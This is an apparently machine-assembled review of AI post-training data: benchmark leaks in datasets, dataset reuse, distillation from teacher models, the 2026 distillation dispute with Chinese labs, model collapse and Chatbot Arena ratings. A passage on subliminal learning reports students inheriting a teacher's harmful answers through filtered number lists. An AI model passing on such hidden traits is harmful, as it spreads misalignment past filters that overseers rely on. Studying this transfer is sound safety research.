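Li and colleagues searched training datasets for 4,406 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. They found 79.48 percent of them in DeepScaleR and 57.97 percent in Big-Math. The developers of Caco-1.3M used both datasets as sources. They did not include Omni-MATH directly, but their dataset still contains 1,672 of the problems, or 37.95 percent. Those problems make up only about 0.1 percent of Caco-1.3M, so a developer who looked through a sample could easily miss them.

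Li and colleagues also traced the leak further, along one path from Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR, LIMO and Light-R1 to Fast-Math-R1, which contains 214 of the problems. In all, they found leaks from five benchmarks involving 19 datasets. They counted only exact matches, so they would have missed reworded questions. Huang and colleagues also looked for close matches and found 36,148 leaked questions from 14 mathematics benchmarks. Many of these questions differed from the originals only in formatting.

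When Huang and colleagues removed the leaked questions from two datasets and trained models of two sizes on each, average test scores rose by 0.2 to 1.7 points in all four comparisons. The datasets' usefulness therefore did not depend on the leaked questions. However, the tests did not include Omni-MATH, so the experiment does not show how much training on Omni-MATH problems raises a model's score on that test.

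Contamination could give a dataset a lasting advantage if it raises the dataset's ranking and the ranking attracts more developers. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics for two models in Cai and colleagues' rankings, which use nine mathematics tests. One of those tests is Omni-MATH, and Li and colleagues found 28.94 percent of it in the dataset. But leaked Omni-MATH problems cannot explain most of the dataset's success, because the dataset raised one model's average by 37.7 points, and a single test can add at most about 11 if the nine count equally.

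### Duplicated ancestry and sampling from roots

A developer who combines several datasets may include the same source twice. The developers of open-instruct-v1 included both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, whose sources include Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues measured a redundancy rate of 46.48 percent in open-instruct-v1, counting only examples whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. This was the highest rate among the 83 datasets, only 17 of which had a rate above 1 percent. Developers whose datasets share ancestors often remove duplicates or change the examples enough that they no longer match.

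As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed building new datasets directly from root datasets. They ranked 212 of these by how often others had reused them and kept 31 in subjects common in post-training. Filtering and removing duplicates then reduced 8.7 million examples to 570,000 instructions.

They then measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. It is 1 if all the items are the same and equals the number of items if they are all completely different. The new dataset scored 452. OpenHermes-2.5 scored 438, the highest of eight existing datasets, and OpenThoughts3, which is twice as large as the new dataset, scored 133.

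The improvement over OpenHermes-2.5 is small, and sampling from roots may not be the cause. Li and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, which could raise the score of almost any large collection, and they did not apply the same filtering to the datasets they compared. Some of the 31 datasets may not be roots. Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, for example, also appears in their list of datasets with duplicated ancestry, which a dataset without ancestors cannot have. The method also still favours popular sources, because they ranked the roots by reuse.

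Li and colleagues did not train a model on the new dataset, so it is unknown whether the extra variety helps. In a related test, Huang and colleagues replaced the leaked questions in DAPO, a dataset of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with questions from Stack Exchange, a source that later datasets had rarely used. A small model trained on the result averaged 15.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the cleaned original. A larger model averaged 29.6, compared with 29.3 and 29.6 in two evaluations of the cleaned original. Huang and colleagues had also chosen replacements that models could learn from, so even the small model's gain may not be due to the use of a neglected source.

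### Why do developers reuse the same datasets?

Li and colleagues chose their 83 starting datasets by downloads, likes and citations, although their appendix replaces citations with the performance of models trained on the data. Either way, the graph leaves out unpopular datasets, which may have drawn on the same sources. Four of the 83 come from one project, Tulu 3, so the graph may count one team's preferences several times.

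Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started from 70 datasets that had performed well in training. In their graph, 16 datasets drew on MATH, 13 on GSM8K and 13 on NuminaMath. This is only a partial check, because they had favoured datasets with enough likes or downloads when choosing which to test.

MATH may be reused so often because it is very useful. Cai and colleagues ranked datasets by how well two models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, performed after training on them. The two rankings were almost the same for mathematics (a correlation of 0.90) but not for general data (−0.32), where a dataset that worked well for one model was, if anything, slightly more likely to work badly for the other. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's status mattered more when the quality of a paper was uncertain. If reputation were the main reason for reusing datasets, reuse should be most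 concentrated in general data, where quality is hardest to predict, but the most reused datasets are in mathematics.

This favours quality over reputation as an explanation, but mathematics and general data differ in other ways. A program can check many mathematics answers, which makes old problems easy to reuse, and general data has many more sources to choose from. Licences could also make one dataset easier to reuse than another of equal quality, and Li and colleagues did not compare licences.

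Reuse can also make a source more useful, which is the second of the four predictions. The developers of Eurus-2-RL-Data turned multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath into open-ended ones, which are harder to guess. Huang and colleagues report that many later datasets inherited these versions. When they tested the same kind of change on two sources, average scores rose by 0.6 and 1.4 points. Each improved version gives developers another reason to use NuminaMath's questions instead of finding new ones.

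An early release does not seem to determine how many later datasets reuse a dataset. GSM8K came out in 2021 and NuminaMath in 2024, yet almost the same number of datasets draw on each. NuminaMath had less time to be reused, but it came out just before the surge in new mathematics datasets and already contained material from older competing datasets.

### Dataset use before lineage tracing

Researchers already relied on a small set of datasets before they began building so many new ones from old ones. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and results, to measure how unevenly papers used the datasets available for each research task, such as recognising faces. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the Gini coefficient, their measure of unevenness, rose by 0.113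 between 2015 and 2020. The median across tasks was 0.60 by 2020. Concentration increased less in language tasks than in others.

They also found that researchers at a handful of elite institutions had created the dominant datasets. This could be a Matthew effect, but large datasets are also expensive to make, which favours rich institutions. Most of these datasets also served as benchmarks, and researchers who want to compare results need to use the same test, whoever created it.

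*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same catalogue to study 3,765 benchmarks. Among language datasets that first had results in 2018, the most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. Among language datasets of all ages, the most popular 10 percent did. Some of the overall inequality is therefore probably due to older datasets having had more time to gain users, but popularity was still very uneven among datasets of the same age.

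Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a top company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. The popular datasets also covered more kinds of tasks, and 35 percent had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. The samples are too small to separate the effect of an institution's reputation from that of the quality of its datasets.

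These studies would be harder to repeat today. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its data remains public. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has been rebuilding it with AI agents, starting with high-impact papers, so the new catalogue will at first overrepresent already prominent work. Counting papers also misses more of a dataset's influence now that developers build so many datasets from earlier ones. A paper that uses Caco-1.3M may never mention DeepScaleR, the source of some of Caco-1.3M's training questions.

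## Learning from the leading models by distillation

AI models wrote the answers in many post-training datasets, so a developer who chooses a dataset often chooses a teacher model too. Distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is the closest thing in AI to an apprenticeship. Among scientists, the students of eminent masters did unusually well, and a master could gain credit and help from them. It is less clear that the most admired AI model makes the best teacher, or that its owner gains anything when others learn from it.

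### How distillation works

Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far reads "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and everything else 2 percent. Ordinary text would show the student only the word Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show it that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than other words. Training reduces the quantity

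−Σ_j Σ_k q(k | s, u_<j) log p(k | s, u_<j)

where s is the prompt, u_<j is the text before position j, and q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token k at that position. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In everyday use, distillation means training a weaker model on text that a stronger one has written:

1. The developer collects prompts, often from existing datasets.
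2. The teacher writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The developer removes duplicates and poor answers.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers, learning to predict each token from the ones before it.

Training on the teacher's text approximates the technical method, using one likely answer in place of everything the teacher might have written. Because it needs only text, it works even with a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private and sells access. Matching probabilities is harder across companies, because both models must divide text into the same tokens. Lambert cites this as one reason the technical method thrives inside a laboratory's own model family.

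Both versions have a weakness when the teacher writes all the text. The student practises continuing the teacher's answers, but in use it has to continue its own, and after one small mistake it may be in a situation it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write while the teacher scores each token with log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gives Canberra 60 percent and Sydney 30 percent, writing Canberra scores log(0.9/0.6), or about +0.41, and writing Sydney scores log(0.08/0.3), or about −1.32. Lambert draws an analogy with a result about imitation learning, in which doubling the length of a task can quadruple the accumulated error of a learner that only watches an expert, but only doubles it for one that the expert corrects.

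### How common teacher-written data has become

Lambert says synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones in instruction data. Leading laboratories still value human judgements of which answer is better. Stanford Alpaca, an early set of answers written by a teacher model, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from roughly 200 tokens to more than 8,000 because reasoning models write out long solutions and developers want student models to learn from every step.

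In China, distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

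Factors other than reputation also affect which model becomes a teacher. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so developers turned more often to open models, which they can run themselves. Habit may matter as well. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, then almost two years old. Their choice could reflect attachment to a familiar name, price, or the time it takes to finish and publish research.

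### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

In 2024, *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* gave reason to doubt that stronger models make better teachers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues trained five base models on answers from twenty teacher models. A larger teacher did not always produce a better student than a smaller one from the same family, and some open models produced better students than GPT-4, then one of the most admired models. The researchers suggested that a teacher's answers also have to suit the student.

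Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, built a larger collection of teacher-written data by having more than 50 models answer the same prompts from over a million real conversations. They compared six of these models as teachers by training a copy of the same student, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, on 250,000 conversations from each. The table shows the students' results on three of the nine tests. The chat score is the student's win rate against a reference model, as decided by an AI judge and adjusted for answer length.

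| Teacher | Parameters | Chat | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52 billion | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 17% | 30% | 29% |
| Command-R-Plus | 104 billion | 13% | 32% | 28% |

The student trained on the largest teacher's answers scored worst on chat. The student taught by the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored best on knowledge, and it tied with Qwen2.5-72B's student on following instructions, given a margin of error of about four points. This Llama came from the same base model as the students, which may have made its answers easier to learn from. On several of the other tests, the students' scores were too close to rank the teachers.

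Feuer and Hegde also checked whether teachers that score higher on a test produce students that score higher on it. They compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.3-70B on six tests, and the higher-scoring teacher produced the higher-scoring student on only three. Six tests are too few to be conclusive, because even if the better teacher produced the better student 80 percent of the time, a result this poor would occur about one time in ten.

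Feuer and Hegde found that mixing answers from several teachers gave no benefit, and the students performed about as well as expected from the average of their sources. This counts against the idea that developers lose something by all learning from one teacher. But the models' answers were also unusually alike, so there may have been little to combine. Combining teachers with different specialities is more promising. Lambert describes how developers of recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one student.

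A teacher can also be too advanced for its student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short solutions, or from smaller teachers, than from the long reasoning of much stronger models. Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using long ones alone.

Choosing a teacher by its fame or benchmark scores is therefore risky, but developers can instead try several teachers on the same student and keep the best result. Each of Feuer and Hegde's larger training runs took about five and a half hours on four high-end chips. Doctoral students cannot test supervisors this way, so where such tests are easy to run, reputation should matter less among developers than it does among scientists. It will still affect which teachers developers think of testing.

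### What a teacher's owner gains

Scientists can gain ideas and credit from their students, but a teacher model, like a downloaded base model, does not change when others use it. Any gain on the teacher's side therefore has to go to the model's owner.

The simplest gain is money, since the owner of a closed model charges for its answers. But a developer can pay for an answer once and use it many times, which a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters was much of the attraction. The owner of an open model earns nothing from a developer who runs the model on their own computers.

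The owner of a closed model can also see what developers ask it, which may reveal the weaknesses of the developers' own models. If many students imitate the same teacher's style and format, other companies may build software around it and AI judges may come to prefer it. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs from more advanced companies.

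A company gains most reliably from distillation when it distils its own best model into smaller student models. It can then sell something nearly as good at a lower cost, and no rival shares the benefit.

But distillation can also help competitors undercut the owner. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that 98 percent of customers would not think it worth paying 10 to 20 times as much for a 1 or 2 percent difference. He may have exaggerated the saving, since in September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of the leader's price. Even a smaller discount threatens profits, though, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes widespread concern that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity.

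The teacher model's owner may not even get credit. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a developer who breaks those terms has good reason not to name the teacher. These restrictions show that closed companies expect to lose more from distillation than they gain, while companies that publish their weights expect the opposite, at least for the models they publish.

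### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Caixin Global (2026) reports. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to the US House of Representatives the same month.

The US government took up the accusation in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they accuse the companies of breaking terms of use, using networks of resellers to get around geographic restrictions, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. They advise American companies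 to share information about suspects and to subtly alter their models' answers so that the answers are less useful for training.

The agencies also call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is not enough evidence for this, because a company can collect a lot of data that adds little to its model. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation would come to about 8 billion tokens if they were as long as the examples in Tülu 3, a 2024 dataset with about 500 tokens per prompt, and about 130 billion if they were as long as those in OpenThoughts 3. The larger figure would be enormous for post-training, but K2-Horizon's pretraining alone used about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text. Data on the scale Anthropic alleged could have taught the Chinese models valuable skills but could not have replaced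 their pretraining. The companies may also have collected much more than Anthropic detected.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not during the period the advisory gives.

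US Commerce Department officials had already raised the issue with Chinese officials in July, at a meeting in Chengdu. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the advisory, attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

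It is harder to tell how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To measure its effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

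American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Lambert reports that Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several prominent American developers that have built products on Chinese open models. Western laboratories also use Chinese models as teachers, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example. Sequoia is an investor, not a neutral observer, but the practice would make sense because open models come with weights and usually with permission to use them.

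### How far behind are the followers?

If being a leading teacher gave a company a growing advantage, the gap between the leaders and other developers should be widening. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for each major open model as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of benchmarks and the day the open model's weights were released.

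| Open model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The gap shows no steady trend. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

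Raschka's dates also suggest that Moonshot had little time to use Claude Fable 5, which the US agencies say the company used to train Kimi K3. A closed model first reached Fable 5's score around June 9, and Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing Kimi K3 on August 21. If Moonshot couldn't use Fable 5 before its release, it had at most about ten weeks. That was enough time to improve Kimi K3's post-training but probably not to build most of its abilities.

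Other measures give gaps of four to seven months. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and made its own estimate of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of test matters a great deal, and Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its time.

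Mozilla also estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month gap in about 11 months. But if open models improve partly by learning from closed ones, their progress could slow as they catch up and have less to copy.

So far, leading closed models have stayed a few months ahead of their followers without widening the gap. No single company has pulled away from the other closed developers either. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index. The steady gap between leaders and followers doesn't show whether followers are learning from each new leader soon after its release or making the same discoveries themselves with fewer chips.

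### Could the gap close without distillation?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will approach the best ones because extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. They start from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L(C) = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the computation used in training, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. Better chips and algorithms give every developer about 3.9 times as much effective computation per dollar each year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold each year, while a "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000.

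With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to 0.09. In this model, the lead in capability eventually shrinks even though the lead in spending keeps growing. The calculation leaves out distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues list among the methods that make good models cheaper to run.

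The result depends on everyone sharing the same improvements in algorithms. If a leading company keeps its best methods secret, the follower's loss falls more slowly. A small difference in loss can also remain noticeable. When two models' losses differ by 0.09, an ideal observer would need only about 30 tokens, on average, to tell which is better, according to Gundlach and colleagues' own formula. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, which matters for AI agents.

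Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, performance had moved closer to the best available. Among models of a similar size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because the formula assumes that every model is learning to predict the same human text. A company that trains on problems it generates is no longer approaching the same limit as its followers. Because laboratories now rely heavily on both methods, the argument is a better guide to pretraining than to the competition as a whole.

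### What students inherit besides skill

Distilling a model partly means training on the data its developers used. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that open models often repeat their post-training examples, sometimes with only small changes such as different options in a multiple-choice question. A base model trained on extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. This is another way an owner can lose its lead, since carefully prepared data may be its main advantage. Tracing documented sources, as Li and colleagues did for datasets, can also miss some of the data a model indirectly learned from.

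A student model can also pick up its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that it contained only numbers and trained a student on it. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

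Students picked up a more worrying trait in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

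The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any model could learn from. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the explanation. If a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs will generally move the student closer to the teacher's new behaviour, and will never move it further away.

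If most developers adapt the same few base models, more teachers and students will share a base, and filtering the text may not stop unwanted traits from passing between them. Models in the same family may not share a base, because developers often train each size separately. These experiments suggest that hidden transfer is unlikely when a company distils a rival's model into a base it trained itself, although the student can still learn errors and habits that are visible in the text.

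### When models train on one another

Student models can later become teachers, and their outputs can end up in the training data of the models that taught them. If each generation learns only from the previous one, errors can build up and rare facts and styles can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Lambert considers this worry outdated. He thinks collapse mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, and that developers avoid it by adding human data, using several teachers, and removing duplicates and poor answers.

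Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out when models collapse in a network where some learn from others. They define collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A stable source is one that does not change, such as a body of human data or a model that nobody retrains. A learning model is unstable if it learns from no stable source, either directly or through other models. Under their assumptions, a model collapses if it is unstable or if it learns, directly or through others, from an unstable model.

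A small calculation shows why one bad source is enough. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average and trains on the same number of examples in every round. The table compares the expected squared error after 100 rounds with that of a model trained once on the same number of real examples.

| What the model learns from in each round | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Only its own output | 101 times |
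| Half real data, half its own output | 1.3 times |
| Half real data, half output from the model in the first row | 26 times |

The last model gets plenty of real data, but it also inherits a share of the growing errors in its other source. By contrast, a model that never trains directly on real data can remain sound if its teacher remains sound. Collapse therefore depends on where a popular teacher's own data comes from. Many students can safely learn from one model if that model is stable or keeps learning from stable sources. If it stops learning from them, its errors spread to its many students.

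Wu and colleagues proved these results for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, and tested them on simulated data and two collections of small images. All the models in their network are trained to learn the same thing, and nobody checks the outputs before training on them. Developers who discard wrong answers, as many do in mathematics and coding, could keep errors from building up in cases where the theory predicts collapse.

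Models that avoid collapse can still lose variety. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis suggesting that when every model in a network learns from all the others, this can improve their performance while making them behave more alike. In the simulations by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, such similarity could hold back a population of skilled agents.

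## Who gives feedback and who receives it

Besides examples, post-training needs feedback from someone or something that judges which of a model's answers are better. Reputation may bring some models more feedback than others, which helps their developers improve them. It may also lead developers to rely on a few trusted judges, whose tastes then shape many models. The public website Chatbot Arena (now Arena) offers the best evidence on whether some models get more feedback, because its operators publish their rules and much of their data.

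### How Chatbot Arena rates models

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site of the same name where a visitor enters a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By May 2025 its operator, LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes and evaluated more than 400 models.

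The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number, R. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins 52 percent. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

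The program also corrects for some pairs meeting more often than others. If one pair is ten times as likely to appear as another, each vote on it counts a tenth as much. Frequent appearances therefore make a model's rating more precise but do not raise it directly. Any advantage has to come from how the developer uses the extra feedback.

Rating each model with a single number is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that when people compare two versions of the same model, the better version wins more often than the ratings predict. It wins about 76 percent of the time when the ratings predict 70 percent. But correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard.

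### Some models appear more often

Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favors the pairs of models whose next vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the results. If two pairs have equally variable results, a pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to come up next as a pair with 10,000. This is the opposite of preferential attachment, where pairs with more votes would be more likely to get the next one.

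In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the site was following this rule. They studied about 2 million votes on 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's votes. The highest figure was 17.9 percent for Meta and 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

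The table shows their estimates of how appearances divided among types of model. The last column divides each share by the number of models.

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of appearances | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open weights | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The average closed model appeared about 1.4 times as often as one with open weights and 2.4 times as often as a fully open one. The gap between organizations was wider. OpenAI accounted for an estimated 20.4 percent of appearances and Google for 19.2 percent. With Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8 percent, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

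Counting how often each company's models appear on the site also understates the difference in how much data the companies get. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public releases or ask for up to 20 percent of the data. This mostly affects open models, because outside companies can host them.

### Testing many versions in private

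Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names, then decide which one to release. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. They identified each model's owner by asking the model itself, so they may have misidentified some.

Private tests give a developer more prompts and let it pick the version that scored best, which may have been partly lucky. If a developer submits identical copies of one model and each gets 3,000 votes, their ratings have a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 10 copies will on average score about 10 points too high, and the highest-rated of 50 about 14.

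LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains, reported as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes. The versions would have to differ in quality, and then choosing the best one would mostly mean releasing a better model.

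Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

A private version can also differ from the model that people eventually get. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the version Meta had released to the public and promised to change its rules.

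### Does more feedback produce a better model?

To find out whether data from Arena helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. All three trained for the same number of steps, but Arena conversations made up a different share of each one's data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

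| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge, so the models had probably become better at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask and the kinds of answers judges like. Almost three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30 percent, so a developer with a moderate amount of data could get much of the benefit.

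LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, had scored the test. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing existing models, so training a model to do better on one may not raise its score on the other by as much. The experiment also varied the mix of training data, not the developer's share of the site's prompts, so it cannot show how much Google would lose if it saw a tenth as many.

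A developer with access to recent prompts may see part of the test in advance. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts their models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. These repeats are too few to explain a doubled win rate, but they would help a little, and prompts on similar subjects would help further.

### The loop from rating to rating

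These findings suggest how an early lead could grow:

1. A model with a high rating appears more often.
2. Its developer sees more prompts and more of the model's wins and losses.
3. The developer uses this data to train a better successor.
4. The successor gets a high rating and appears more often in turn.

Under LMArena's rules of May 2025, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, then a weight of 1, but the ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3. If 50 established models were competing, the top ten would get 43 percent of the places, instead of the 20 percent they would get with equal weights. The model in eleventh place would appear a third as often as the one in tenth, even if their ratings were almost equal.

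The second step follows from how the site works. The evidence for the third comes from the experiment with one small model and an AI judge, and nobody has shown that the data a leading company gains this way raises its next model's rating among human voters. The loop also doesn't necessarily widen gaps. New models had the highest weight, which helped newcomers, although companies that could afford to release many models benefited most. A leader's extra data may also help it little if it has already collected far more from its own customers.

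A researcher could test the whole loop by comparing developers whose models finished just above the tenth-place cutoff with those whose models finished just below it, to see whose next models improved more. Bol and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study Dutch grants.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was room, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said that large companies submitted more models because they made more, and that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable for visitors.

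LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the site's activity, not the 8.8 percent it attributed to Singh and colleagues. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues' own estimates give 38.6 percent when open-weight models are included.

The operators changed some of their rules. In May 2025 they promised a public list of retired models, because Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that never or almost never appeared anymore, while the official list named only 47. They also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from September 2025 any model tested anonymously carried a "preliminary" label until it collected enough new votes after its release. The label directly addresses the problem of picking the best of many tests, because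 new votes remove the part of a score that came from luck.

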